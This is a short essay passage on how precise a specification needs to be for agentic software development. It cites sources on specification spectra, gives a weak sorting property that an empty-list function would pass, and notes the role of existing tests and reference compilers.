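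A specification also doesn't have to be equally precise everywhere. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes a range from single examples through general properties to types, which restrict the kinds of value a program can handle. A property can easily be too weak. The one it gives for a sorting function requires only that no number in the result is smaller than the one before, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* argues that the total cost is lowest somewhere between no specification and a complete one, with enough executable checks that reviewers don't have to guess.

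These replies work best when the important requirements are easy to state briefly or somebody has already turned them into checks. The rules for parsing broken web pages are long and intricate, but Stenström could use thousands of existing tests, and Carlini could use GCC as a reference. The objection is stronger for new software without such tests or a reference, because someone still has to decide what the program should do, including who may open which bill.
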